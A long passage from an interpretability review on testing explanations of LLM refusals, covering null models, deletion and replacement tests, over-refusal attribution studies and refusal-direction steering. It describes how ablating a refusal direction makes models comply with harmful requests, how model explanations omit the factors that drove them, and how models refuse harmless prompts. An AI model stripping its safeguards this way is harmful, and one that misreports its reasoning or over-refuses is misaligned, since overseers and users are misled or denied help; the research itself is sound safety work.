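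The second null applies the same recipe to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before safety training. If a direction explains what safety training taught the model, the recipe should not find an equally effective direction in the earlier copy. A clear difference in effectiveness would show that ordinary pretraining on text had not already produced the whole effect.

However, the early model may already refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compares models before and after this later training, cites earlier findings that base models decline some harmful requests and contain an extractable refusal direction. Presumably they learned to refuse from text in which people, or other chatbots, decline requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports similar continuity between later stages. The researchers took a refusal vector from a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning,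 in which a model learns from example replies, and used it to steer versions with further refusal training. They also re-estimated the vector in each version to check whether the model had stopped responding to any such direction or the direction had only rotated. In most cases the old and new vectors had fairly similar effects.

If the recipe gives the same result before and after safety training, it may not detect what the training changed, or the training may have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The first explanation is the natural one when the comparison is with a random network. Using an early checkpoint instead would also require measuring how often that checkpoint refuses, and the comparison then becomes a study of how refusal develops.

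The third null resets all the weights. A random transformer produces gibberish and refuses nothing, so steering it is uninformative. But a difference-in-means vector will probably still separate harmful from harmless prompts, because harmful prompts contain different words and the results of Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve such differences. The random model's accuracy is the part that vocabulary alone explains, and only the trained model's accuracy above that level could reflect learning. This null is therefore useful for checking only the weakest claim about a direction, that one can read the concept from the activations. Resetting everything except the trained embeddings would show how much of the separation existed before the first layer.

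### Why the whole search must be rerun

Researchers usually compute a candidate refusal direction for every combination of layer and token position, score them all, and keep the best. With 32 layers and 5 positions, there are 160 candidates. If none of them had any real effect, a test at the 5% level would still pass 160 × 0.05 = 8 of them on average. If the candidates were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be $1 - 0.95^{160}$, or 99.97%. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their scores are correlated and the chance is lower, but the average is still 8. The search in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covered 16 layers and 7 positions, or 112 candidates, of which an average of 5.6 would pass by chance.

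Choosing the best layer and position with the real labels, then computing shuffled vectors only there, overstates the evidence. Suppose a shuffled vector at that layer and position matches the real effect 2% of the time. If the search had 160 independent chances to find an effect that large, it would find at least one 96% of the time even with meaningless labels.

The remedy is to treat the search as part of the method. For each shuffle, recompute all 160 vectors, score them and keep the best score. The real direction's best score then competes with the best scores of the shuffled searches:

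$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one}\}}{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled searches}\}}$$

If none of 99 shuffled searches matches the real search's score, $p$ is 0.01. This accounts for the overlap between layers, because each shuffled search has the same overlap. It requires scoring 99 × 160 = 15,840 vectors, each of which means running the model on a set of prompts. The alternative is to test only the chosen candidate and require $p \le 0.05/160$, which takes at least 3,199 shuffles, though only at one layer and position.

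The search with shuffled labels is still needed even if the winning vector is tested on fresh prompts. Fresh prompts show whether the vector really changes refusals or just happened to fit the prompts used in the search. But some arbitrary vectors may also really change refusals, for example by disrupting the model's output in general, and a wide search is good at finding them. Only the shuffled search shows how strong an effect can be found without any information about which prompts are harmful.

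A direction that switches most replies between refusal and compliance would presumably have a much larger effect than anything found in a shuffled search. The correction matters more when effects are small or many candidates are tested. Even if none of an SAE's 73,728 latents were related to refusal, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 3,700 of them as "refusal latents", and many of those would have a convincing label.

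## Changing the prompt: deletion and replacement tests

Randomisation tests can expose an explanation that doesn't depend on the model, but they can't show that the highlighted words led to the refusal. A more direct test is to change those words and run the prompt again. If an attribution gives "kill" a high score, removing that word should make the model refuse much less often, while removing a low-scoring word should make little difference.

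### Deletion curves and the ERASER scores

*RISE* (2018), which introduced an attribution method for images, proposed two tests of this kind. In the deletion test, one removes parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If $R_k$ is the probability of a refusal after $k$ of the $n$ words have gone, the area under the resulting curve is roughly the average

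$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} R_k$$

A small area is good because it means the probability dropped early. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order, so a large area is good in that test.

Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" with probability 0.80, any shortened version that keeps "kill" with probability 0.75, and any version without "kill" with probability 0.10. The area under the deletion curve is 0.19 if an attribution ranks "kill" first of the seven words, compared with 0.68 if it ranks "kill" last.

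Deletion and insertion tests can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused attribution maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. It argues for deletion because the first few removals leave an input close to the real one, whereas insertion starts from something arbitrary, such as a black image.

For text, the usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation here is a set of words $r$ from the prompt $x$. Written for refusals, with $R$ as the refusal probability, the two scores are

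$$\text{comprehensiveness} = R(x) - R(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = R(x) - R(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the prompt without those words and $R(r)$ is the refusal probability for those words alone. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. In the Python case, the explanation "kill" has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, so it does very well on both.

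Judging an explanation requires both scores. Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a child process?" and either "kill" or "child" is enough to cause the refusal. The explanation "kill" then has excellent sufficiency but a comprehensiveness near zero, because the model still refuses when "kill" is deleted and "child" remains. If the model refuses only when both words are present, "kill" has high comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency.

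An attribution gives every word a score and doesn't say where to stop, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big[ R(x) - R(x \setminus r_k) \big]$$

Here $r_k$ contains the top-scoring words up to cut-off $k$, and the cut-offs in $B$ are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These cut-offs suit long documents better than chat prompts, because even 10% of a seven-word question is less than one word.

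DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words, and the comparison separates plausibility from faithfulness fairly well. In a dataset of clinical trial reports, the words to which the model paid most attention matched the passages that people had marked far better than random words did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing them affected the model's confidence no more than removing random words did. That model was poor at its task, but on a fact-checking dataset, where the model was much better, attention again hardly beat random words on comprehensiveness (0.037 against 0.034). LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs, reached 0.212. DeYoung and colleagues still consider how to measure faithfulness an open question. The main reason for doubt is what deletion does to a text.

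### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Deleting "kill" from "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves an off-distribution prompt, one unlike the inputs the model normally receives. The model may stop refusing because the sentence is broken rather than because "kill" is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. When they trained new networks on damaged photographs, accuracy on such photographs rose to 63.53%. The damaged photographs evidently still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on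 such images.

Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which made that ranking look good. When they retrained the network, accuracy held until the deletions reached the informative features. On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random choice of pixels.

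But the retrained network is not the one that the attribution was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how much it can matter. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the label copies the first. An attribution marks the first flip for some models and the second for others. Replacing it with one that always marks the first flip removes all information about the model but improves the ROAR score, because deleting the first flip leaves nothing from which to learn the label. Blurring real saliency maps also improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. ROAR therefore partly measures which inputs are useful for the task, whether or not the original model used them.

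Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with the usual argument for retraining. They say that for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change in output. They worry instead that the model never learned from data how to respond to inputs with missing words, so its response depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned, but an explanation based on these responses partly reflects those chance factors.

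Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on cut-down texts from the start. Each training batch contains every text twice, once intact and once with most of its words removed at random, both with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and changed some explanation scores a lot. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they searched random sets of words for the one with the best sufficiency. In ordinary models the best sets averaged −1.5 points, meaning the model was slightly more confident when it saw only those words than when it saw the full text. In models trained on cut-down texts the average was 15.4 points. They explain that words that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. A search for the explanation with the best ERASER scores may therefore find a quirk in how the model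 handles incomplete texts.

Neither remedy is practical for a chat model. The ROAR experiments took 1,350 training runs, with five networks for each combination of 18 methods, five levels of deletion and three datasets. Nobody can retrain a large language model that many times to check an attribution. A short round of fine-tuning on cut-down prompts would be feasible, but it isn't clear what reply the model should learn. Hase and colleagues give each fragment the label of the full text. Trained that way, the model would learn to refuse "How do I my neighbour?" because the full request was harmful, and the fine-tuning would have changed the behaviour that needed explaining.

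An easier precaution is to hide words from the model's attention instead of cutting them out. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of ordinary models. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from attention or replaced them with a special mask token, and cutting the words out was up to 4.7 points worse. Most chat models have no mask token, but hiding words from attention is possible for any open-weight model. Another precaution is to report the effect of removing random words, as DeYoung and colleagues did. If deleting "a" or "process" lowers refusals nearly as much as deleting "kill", the damage to the sentence is probably responsible. Chat models also tend to answer a fragment by asking what the user meant, and annotators disagree about whether that is a refusal. Editing activations raises a similar problem, because the edited activations can be far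 from anything the model normally produces.

### Deleting a word can change the request

In tests of refusal, deleting a word can also change what the prompt asks for, and therefore whether the model should refuse. Retraining wouldn't solve this problem.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called XSB, which includes pairs of prompts that illustrate this. One harmless prompt asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to strangle a person. Deleting "strangle" from the unsafe prompt leaves nothing harmful, so a model that responds to the meaning of the whole request should stop refusing. A model that merely reacts to the word "strangle" would stop too. Comprehensiveness is high in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a model is sensitive to the word itself or responding to a real change in meaning,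 which is usually what we want to know about refusals.

The Python prompt is harmless, but deleting words from it also gives ambiguous results. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to reduce over-refusal, uses nearly the same prompt and notes that the prompt contains the phrase "how to kill a python". The model might be reacting to the word "kill", misreading "python" as the snake, or tending to refuse any request to interfere with a running computer. The table gives invented refusal probabilities under each of these hypotheses.

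| Prompt | Reacts to "kill" | Takes the python for a snake | Wary of interfering with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| How do I a Python process? | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| kill | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| How do I terminate a Python process? | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| How do I kill a Java process? | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The ERASER scores use only the first three rows, which are the same under every hypothesis. The message "kill" is alarming on its own, however the model interpreted the full question. The last two rows distinguish the hypotheses because each changes one thing and leaves a grammatical, harmless question about stopping a program.

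This kind of meaning-controlled replacement also avoids most of the off-distribution problem, but it takes more work than deletion because someone has to confirm that the new prompt is as harmless (or as harmful) as the old one. No synonym is exact, either. "Terminate" is more formal than "kill" and more common in technical writing, so refusals might drop because of the change in register. Trying several synonyms helps, and some concept benchmarks use edits written by people for this reason.

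### Attribution studies of over-refusal

Several recent studies use attribution to explain why models refuse harmless prompts, and most trace the refusals to individual words. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to write 582 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65% of them, compared with at most 14% of the prompts in any of eight comparison sets. They then scored each token by the size of its gradient and found that words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" ranked highest. They concluded that over-refusal is mostly shortcut learning, in which a model relies on alarming words and neglects their context.

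The gradient scores are weak support for this. They measure size but not sign, so the reassuring randomisation results for text don't cover them. The choice of prompts also matters, because one of the three kinds of edit in the search added sensitive words, and any method that favours vivid words would have found plenty of them. To get more refusals in the attribution runs, Wu and colleagues gave the model a system prompt that told it to refuse unsafe instructions, so the results describe its behaviour under that instruction.

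Their better evidence is a few hand-made replacements. The model refused to give a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor" but complied when "dangerous" was changed to "bold" and "explode" to "burst". It refused a question about how to "bomb" a test at school but answered one about how to "fail" it. In both pairs the meaning stays roughly the same, which supports the shortcut explanation, although the cake edit changes two words, so we can't tell which mattered. A third pair is less convincing because replacing "overpower someone with spiciness" with "impress someone with spiciness" changes what is being requested.

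Yuan and colleagues compared attributions with human annotations of the words in each XSB prompt likely to cause a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, SHAP picked out the annotated words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76, and feature ablation with 0.71. Yuan and colleagues treated the annotations as ground truth and chose SHAP for the rest of their work. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies, however, that agreement with the annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Feature ablation is the closest of the three to a deletion test, since it masks one token at a time and records how the output changes, yet it had the lowest accuracy. Masking may give noisy results, or the annotators may sometimes have been wrong about which words the model reacts to.

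They also used SHAP to guide changes to the prompts. When another language model rephrased the prompts to avoid the flagged words while keeping the intent, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the 340 safe prompts rose from 91.6% to 98.7%. This is close to a meaning-controlled replacement test, but rephrasing a question usually makes it clearer in other ways. A good control would rephrase the same prompts but keep the flagged words. The model also refused only about 29 of the safe prompts before the rephrasing, which is a small sample for judging an attribution method.

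Two studies from 2026 suggest that looking for alarming words may miss part of the cause. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the explicitly harmful words are removed. In a request for help with a crime, that could be an innocent opening such as "Write a step-by-step guide to". The study found that the harmless queries a model refused were closer to these triggers in its activations than the harmless queries it answered. This correlation could arise from shared topics. But if a model has learned to associate ordinary phrasing with refusal, an annotator looking for suspicious words would not mark that phrasing.

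*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks for the cause of false refusals in the training data. It splits the model replies used for safety training into the refusal itself and the reasons that follow, and finds that the refusal statements contribute significantly to false refusals. Attribution over the prompt could not reveal this, because at best it shows which words a model has become sensitive to, not why the model became sensitive to them.

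### ConceptX: Shapley values over content words

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) combines attribution with replacement. Its method, ConceptX, scores only the content words of a prompt, such as nouns and verbs. "Concepts" here are these input words, not directions in the model's activations.

ConceptX samples many combinations of the content words. For each combination $S$, it keeps the words in $S$ and changes the others in one of three ways: it deletes them, replaces them with neutral words chosen by GPT-4o mini, or replaces them with antonyms from a dictionary. The function words stay in place, so the replaced versions remain grammatical. The model answers the altered prompt, and a small embedding model turns the answer into a vector. The value of the combination is the cosine similarity between this vector and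 the vector of a target text $t$:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(\mathrm{Emb}(f(S)),\ \mathrm{Emb}(t)\big)$$

The target is usually the model's original reply, but can also be a reference text or a single word such as "harmful". A word's score is the average value of the sampled combinations that include it minus the average value of those that don't.

To test faithfulness, Amara and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring words of a prompt, replaced the rest with ellipses, and measured how similar the new reply was to the original. This is a sufficiency test that uses similarity instead of probability. They compared ConceptX with random scores and with TokenSHAP, an earlier Shapley method that deletes tokens of every kind. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP on all three models. But the main test used prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as "How does the temperature affect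 the speed of sound?", so it provides little evidence about refusals.

Similarity is a doubtful measure for refusals because they resemble one another. Suppose that a refusal has a similarity of 0.95 to the original refusal and an answer has a similarity of 0.20. If a single word causes the refusal, its score is 0.75, which is ideal. Now suppose that the prompt contains $m$ words, each of which is enough for a refusal. One of them makes a difference only when all the others are absent, which is true of a share $1/2^{m-1}$ of the combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, its score is

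$$\frac{0.95 - 0.20}{2^{m-1}}$$

With six such words, each scores only 0.023. Exact Shapley values would give each word 0.125 because they put more weight on combinations with very few words.

Refusals still vary a little in wording. A model may write "I can't help with harming a python" when the prompt mentions Python and "I can't help with that" when it doesn't. If this lowers the similarity by 0.05, "Python" scores about 0.05 and ranks above all six words that cause the refusal. When a model refuses most altered prompts, the ranking therefore depends largely on which words the refusals repeat. Using the probability of refusal, or a classifier's label for the reply, as the value fixes this without changing the rest of the method.

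### Does a useful edit show a faithful explanation?

Amara and colleagues also tested ConceptX on harmful replies. They took 1,113 prompts from Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark, removed the word each method ranked highest, and gave the shortened prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct. A judge model rated the replies for harm from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| How the word was chosen | Average harm score |
|---|---|
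| No word removed | 2.51 |
| At random | 2.30 |
| TokenSHAP | 2.14 |
| ConceptX, deletion version | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to name the word | 1.86 |

ConceptX clearly did better than TokenSHAP and random choice, but part of its advantage may come from choosing only among content words. The random method could pick any token, including "the", and removing "the" rarely changes what a prompt asks for. The random method still achieved over a third of ConceptX's reduction. A fairer baseline would choose a random content word.

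In the last row, GPT-4o mini saw only the text of the prompt, not how Mistral processed it, yet changing the words it chose reduced harm slightly more. Removing the most harmful-sounding word from a harmful request often makes the request harmless, and any competent reader can find that word. A reduction in harm therefore shows that the edit was useful, but not that the explanation accurately describes how Mistral processed the prompt. Self-Reminder, which adds instructions to behave responsibly and doesn't identify any words, had the best score, 1.79.

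Replacing words with antonyms helped less than deleting them, with a score of 2.08 for the same version of ConceptX. Amara and colleagues explain that many nouns have no antonym, so the method inserts a random word instead, and the harmful intent tends to survive. If so, the effect of each edit depended on how much of the request's meaning it destroyed. Testing faithfulness would require holding the harmfulness of the request constant and predicting which edits change the model's reply, including edits that a human reader would think irrelevant.

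### When the model explains itself

Chat models often give a reason for refusing, and replacement can test those reasons as well. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare the concepts that affect a model's answer with the concepts that its explanation mentions. A concept here is a piece of information in the question, such as a person's age, and the researchers change it while keeping everything else the same. Its causal effect is the average change in the distribution of answers $Y$ over the possible new values $c'$:

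$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big( P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x) \big)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect is the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question, so it is high when the explanation is more likely to cite concepts with a large effect on the answer than concepts with little or none.

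GPT-4o listed the concepts and wrote the edited questions, and each model answered every question 50 times. If a model refuses 80% of the time, the rate measured from only 50 replies is typically off by five or six percentage points. Matton and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that pools evidence from related concepts in different questions.

On 30 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 had a faithfulness of 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), and all three models are now old, so the kinds of error matter more than the ranking. One error related to safety appeared in a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One checked the oven, the other asked for help with measurements, and the models had to say who was generally incompetent.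 All three nearly always chose "Undetermined", and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the behaviour was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models frequently picked the man who had asked for help.

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth, which had a causal effect of 0.64, but every one mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues found the same pattern in many other questions and conclude that the explanations hide the influence of safety measures. For these questions, it seems solid that the models avoided a judgement partly because of the social information and didn't say so. It is a reasonable guess that safety training caused this, and one could check by running the same edits on a version of the model from before that training. Choosing "Undetermined" from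 a list is also milder than refusing a request.

Explanations also omit influential concepts when the topic isn't sensitive. On 30 medical exam questions, faithfulness was even lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one question, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when editing the questions. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because the model may still infer the old value of a changed concept from another one.

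The measure could be applied to a case like Llama 2's refusal to help kill a Python process, for which it gave harm to a living being as its reason. In an invented example, a model reacts to the word "kill". Changing the verb to "terminate" lowers its refusal probability from 0.80 to 0.08, a divergence of 1.22, while changing "Python" to "Java" lowers it only to 0.76, a divergence of 0.005. If this model still gave harm to a living being as its reason, a user would wrongly conclude that it had mistaken the program for an animal.

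## Changing the activations: adding and removing a refusal direction

Changing the words of a prompt shows which words a refusal depends on, but not how the model gets from those words to the refusal. Researchers can test whether a refusal direction explains that step by keeping the prompt the same and changing the activations. If the explanation is right, adding the direction should make the model refuse a harmless prompt, and removing it should make the model stop refusing a harmful one.

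### Thirteen models, one vector each

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used another 32 of each kind to pick one vector, favouring vectors that induced refusal when added, prevented it when removed and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little. The final tests used another 100 of each kind.

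Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and seldom refused the harmless ones. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless instructions too, and ablating its direction made them refuse harmful ones much less often. The pattern held across all five model families, although their developers had used two kinds of safety training.

Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method can't distinguish compliance from gibberish, since neither usually contains those phrases. They therefore also used Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, which labelled many of the replies after ablation as unsafe. This is good evidence that ablation did more than make the models incoherent, because gibberish would rarely amount to a harmful answer.

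One of the harmless instructions asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The refusal is coherent but fits two explanations equally well. The vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous and refuse as it would any dangerous request. Or the vector may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then supplied a typical reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They use the name "refusal direction" to describe its effect, and say that it could instead represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

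They also call their result more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction, and later studies found several directions that change refusals. Still, the experiment shows that changing the direction changes these models' replies, so the direction is not a by-product that later layers ignore.

### Scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The two interventions resemble the deletion and insertion tests for attributions, with a direction in place of the highlighted words. Barez and colleagues give formulas that make the comparison more exact. Let $S$ be the part of the model under test, and let $R$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model normally refuses. $R_{\setminus S}$ is the share it refuses when the experimenter replaces the activations of $S$ with reference values, such as those from harmless prompts. $R_S$ is the share it refuses when the experimenter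 keeps $S$ and replaces everything else. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{R_{\setminus S}}{R}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{R_S}{R}$$

If a model normally refuses 95% of harmful prompts but refuses 19% after the experimenter replaces $S$, the necessity of $S$ is 1 − 0.19/0.95 = 0.80.

Specificity compares the effect on refusal with the effects on other behaviours. If $s_B$ is the average change in behaviour $B$ when the experimenter replaces $S$, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains refusal and a set of control behaviours, then

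$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s_{\text{refusal}}|}{\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} |s_B|}$$

Suppose the intervention lowers the refusal rate by 0.76, accuracy in arithmetic by 0.04 and the share of polite replies by 0.15. Specificity is then 0.76/0.95 = 0.80. The score depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the experimenter adds 20 unrelated behaviours, and each appears to change by 0.02 because of sampling noise, specificity drops to 0.56. The noise can't cancel because the formula adds absolute changes. A useless component can also get a perfect score of 1 if it lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 and affects nothing else. Studies therefore need to report the size of the effect with the score, and scores are comparable only between studies that use the same control behaviours.

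Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate any claim about a model's internals on five dimensions, and these three scores make up one of them. The table lists each dimension and the checks they recommend for steering vectors.

| Dimension | What it measures | Checks for a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match causal effects | Compare predicted effects of the intervention with observed ones |
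| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | Test all the relevant behaviours |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Vary the steering strength, random seed and wording of prompts |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Measure the effect, its specificity and side effects |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Explain what the prompts behind the vector share, and look for confounding factors |

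The experiment by Arditi and colleagues mainly tests causal validity. An explanation can score well on that and still be incomplete. In the invented case above, the remaining 19% of refusals might all be about weapons, in which case the direction would explain none of the model's refusals on that topic. Barez and colleagues propose a measure that would reveal this, called behavioural coverage, which is the share of prompts on which the intervention has at least some minimum effect. Human interpretability is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and a high score on it can't make up for a low score on the other criteria.

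### What adding a vector leaves untested

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Ablation tests necessity roughly as the formula defines it. But adding the vector does not establish sufficiency in the strict sense, which requires the experimenter to replace everything outside $S$ so that the refusal has to come from $S$ alone. When the vector is added on a harmless prompt, the rest of the model keeps working normally, and any part of it may contribute to the refusal.

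Suppose a model refuses only if its activation along the direction is high and a separate signal marks the text as a request. The harmless test prompts are all instructions, so the request signal is always present, and adding the vector produces a refusal every time. If the experimenter had kept only the activation along the direction and taken all other activations from a newspaper article, the model would not have refused, because the direction triggers a refusal only when the request signal is also present.

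Later layers also have to turn the signal into words such as "I cannot". Unless $S$ included those layers, the strict test would fix them at reference values too, so a single direction would probably fail the test even if it were the model's only signal for refusal. The test makes more sense for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Even so, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They recommend a sufficiency test for circuits and SAE latents but not for steering vectors.

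A better match for the addition experiment is a score that they call counterfactual effect recovery. The experimenter runs the model on a harmless prompt but gives $S$ the activations it has on a harmful one:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{patched}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}{R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}$$

If the model refuses 2% of harmless prompts, 95% of harmful ones and 60% of the patched ones, recovery is 0.58/0.93, or about 0.62. Unlike addition, patching uses a value the model itself produces. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, harmful prompts have an average first coordinate of 3, and the vector to add is (2, 0). Addition would move a harmless prompt with a first coordinate of 2 to 4, one standard deviation above the harmful average. Patching in the average harmful value would move it to 3.

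### Comparing with random directions

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its replies, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each necessity or sufficiency test with the same test on random components of matched size. For a refusal vector, this is usually a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, ran this control while studying three reasons for not answering: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They computed a direction for each reason from 64 pairs of prompts and tested it on 128 other pairs, mainly with the model Qwen3-4B. Adding or subtracting the directions changed how often the model declined to answer, mostly in the middle layers. Random vectors of the same length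 produced no clear systematic change at any strength. They ran this control only once, compared with three times for the main experiment, so it could have missed a small effect, though it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

The comparison is less clean in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which studies refusals unrelated to harm. When Qwen3-1.7B can't answer a factual question, it either declines or makes up an answer. Kazei trained a probe to tell the two cases apart and pushed the activation along the probe's direction just before the reply began. The controls were three random vectors of the same length and the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

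Kazei first tried to turn made-up answers into refusals, using 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When a vector 0.9 times as long as the activation was added, 29 replies opened with a typical refusal phrase, up from 3 without it. A judge model counted 9 of the complete replies as refusals, up from none. The control vectors produced up to 12 refusal openings and up to 4 judged refusals, so Kazei slightly overstates the result in reporting that the controls had no effect. The difference in openings is clear, but with 30 questions, the difference between 9 and 4 judged refusals could easily be chance.

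Pushing the other way gave a much clearer result. On 30 questions the model had originally declined, a push of 0.3 times the activation's length along the probe's direction left only 12 refusals, while the control vectors left 29 or 30. But at 1.2 times the activation's length, one of the three random vectors turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers. An experimenter who tested only that vector at that strength could have mistaken a random direction for a refusal direction.

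Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found a larger effect of random vectors on harmful output. They used synthetic stories to build vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. In one experiment they steered models with five safety-related vectors and, for comparison, three random ones, on prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. An automatic grader gave higher scores to more harmful replies. A strength of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as the activation, and a minus sign means they subtracted the vector. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on the larger of two prompt sets.

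| Strength | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-concept vectors | 0.549 | 0.586 | 0.527 | 0.215 | 0.079 |
| Random vectors | 0.400 | 0.489 | 0.527 | 0.482 | 0.377 |

The safety vectors lowered the score only when added, as expected if their direction mattered. The random vectors lowered it whether added or subtracted, which suggests that the size of the disturbance caused the drop. At strength 0.5, the random vectors' reduction was a third of the safety vectors' (0.150 versus 0.448), but at 0.25 it was only about a seventh. The result at 0.25 is therefore better evidence that direction matters, although the effect is smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, the safety vectors at 0.5 lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and the random ones only to 0.332. In Gemma-2-9B, neither kind made much difference, but the score started at only 0.101, so there was little harm to remove.

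### Why random vectors are easy to beat

A random vector is spread almost evenly across thousands of directions, most of which the model may hardly use. The concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues are far more concentrated. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but just 46 dimensions account for 90% of the concept vectors' total squared length. A random vector has, on average, only about 1% (46/4,096) of its squared length in those 46 dimensions. Giving a random vector the same length as a refusal vector therefore doesn't make it disturb the model's concepts as strongly, and the refusal vector might outperform random vectors simply because it represents a concept, even if that concept isn't refusal.

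A stricter control would use vectors for unrelated concepts. In one of Scherbakov and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B normally offered to help when asked about a new office policy, but when steered towards terseness, its whole reply was "I can't help with that." A refusal counter would score this as a refusal, even though the vector was for terseness. If vectors for terseness, formality or pessimism induced refusals about as often as the refusal vector, the case for the refusal vector would be much weaker than a comparison with random vectors suggests.

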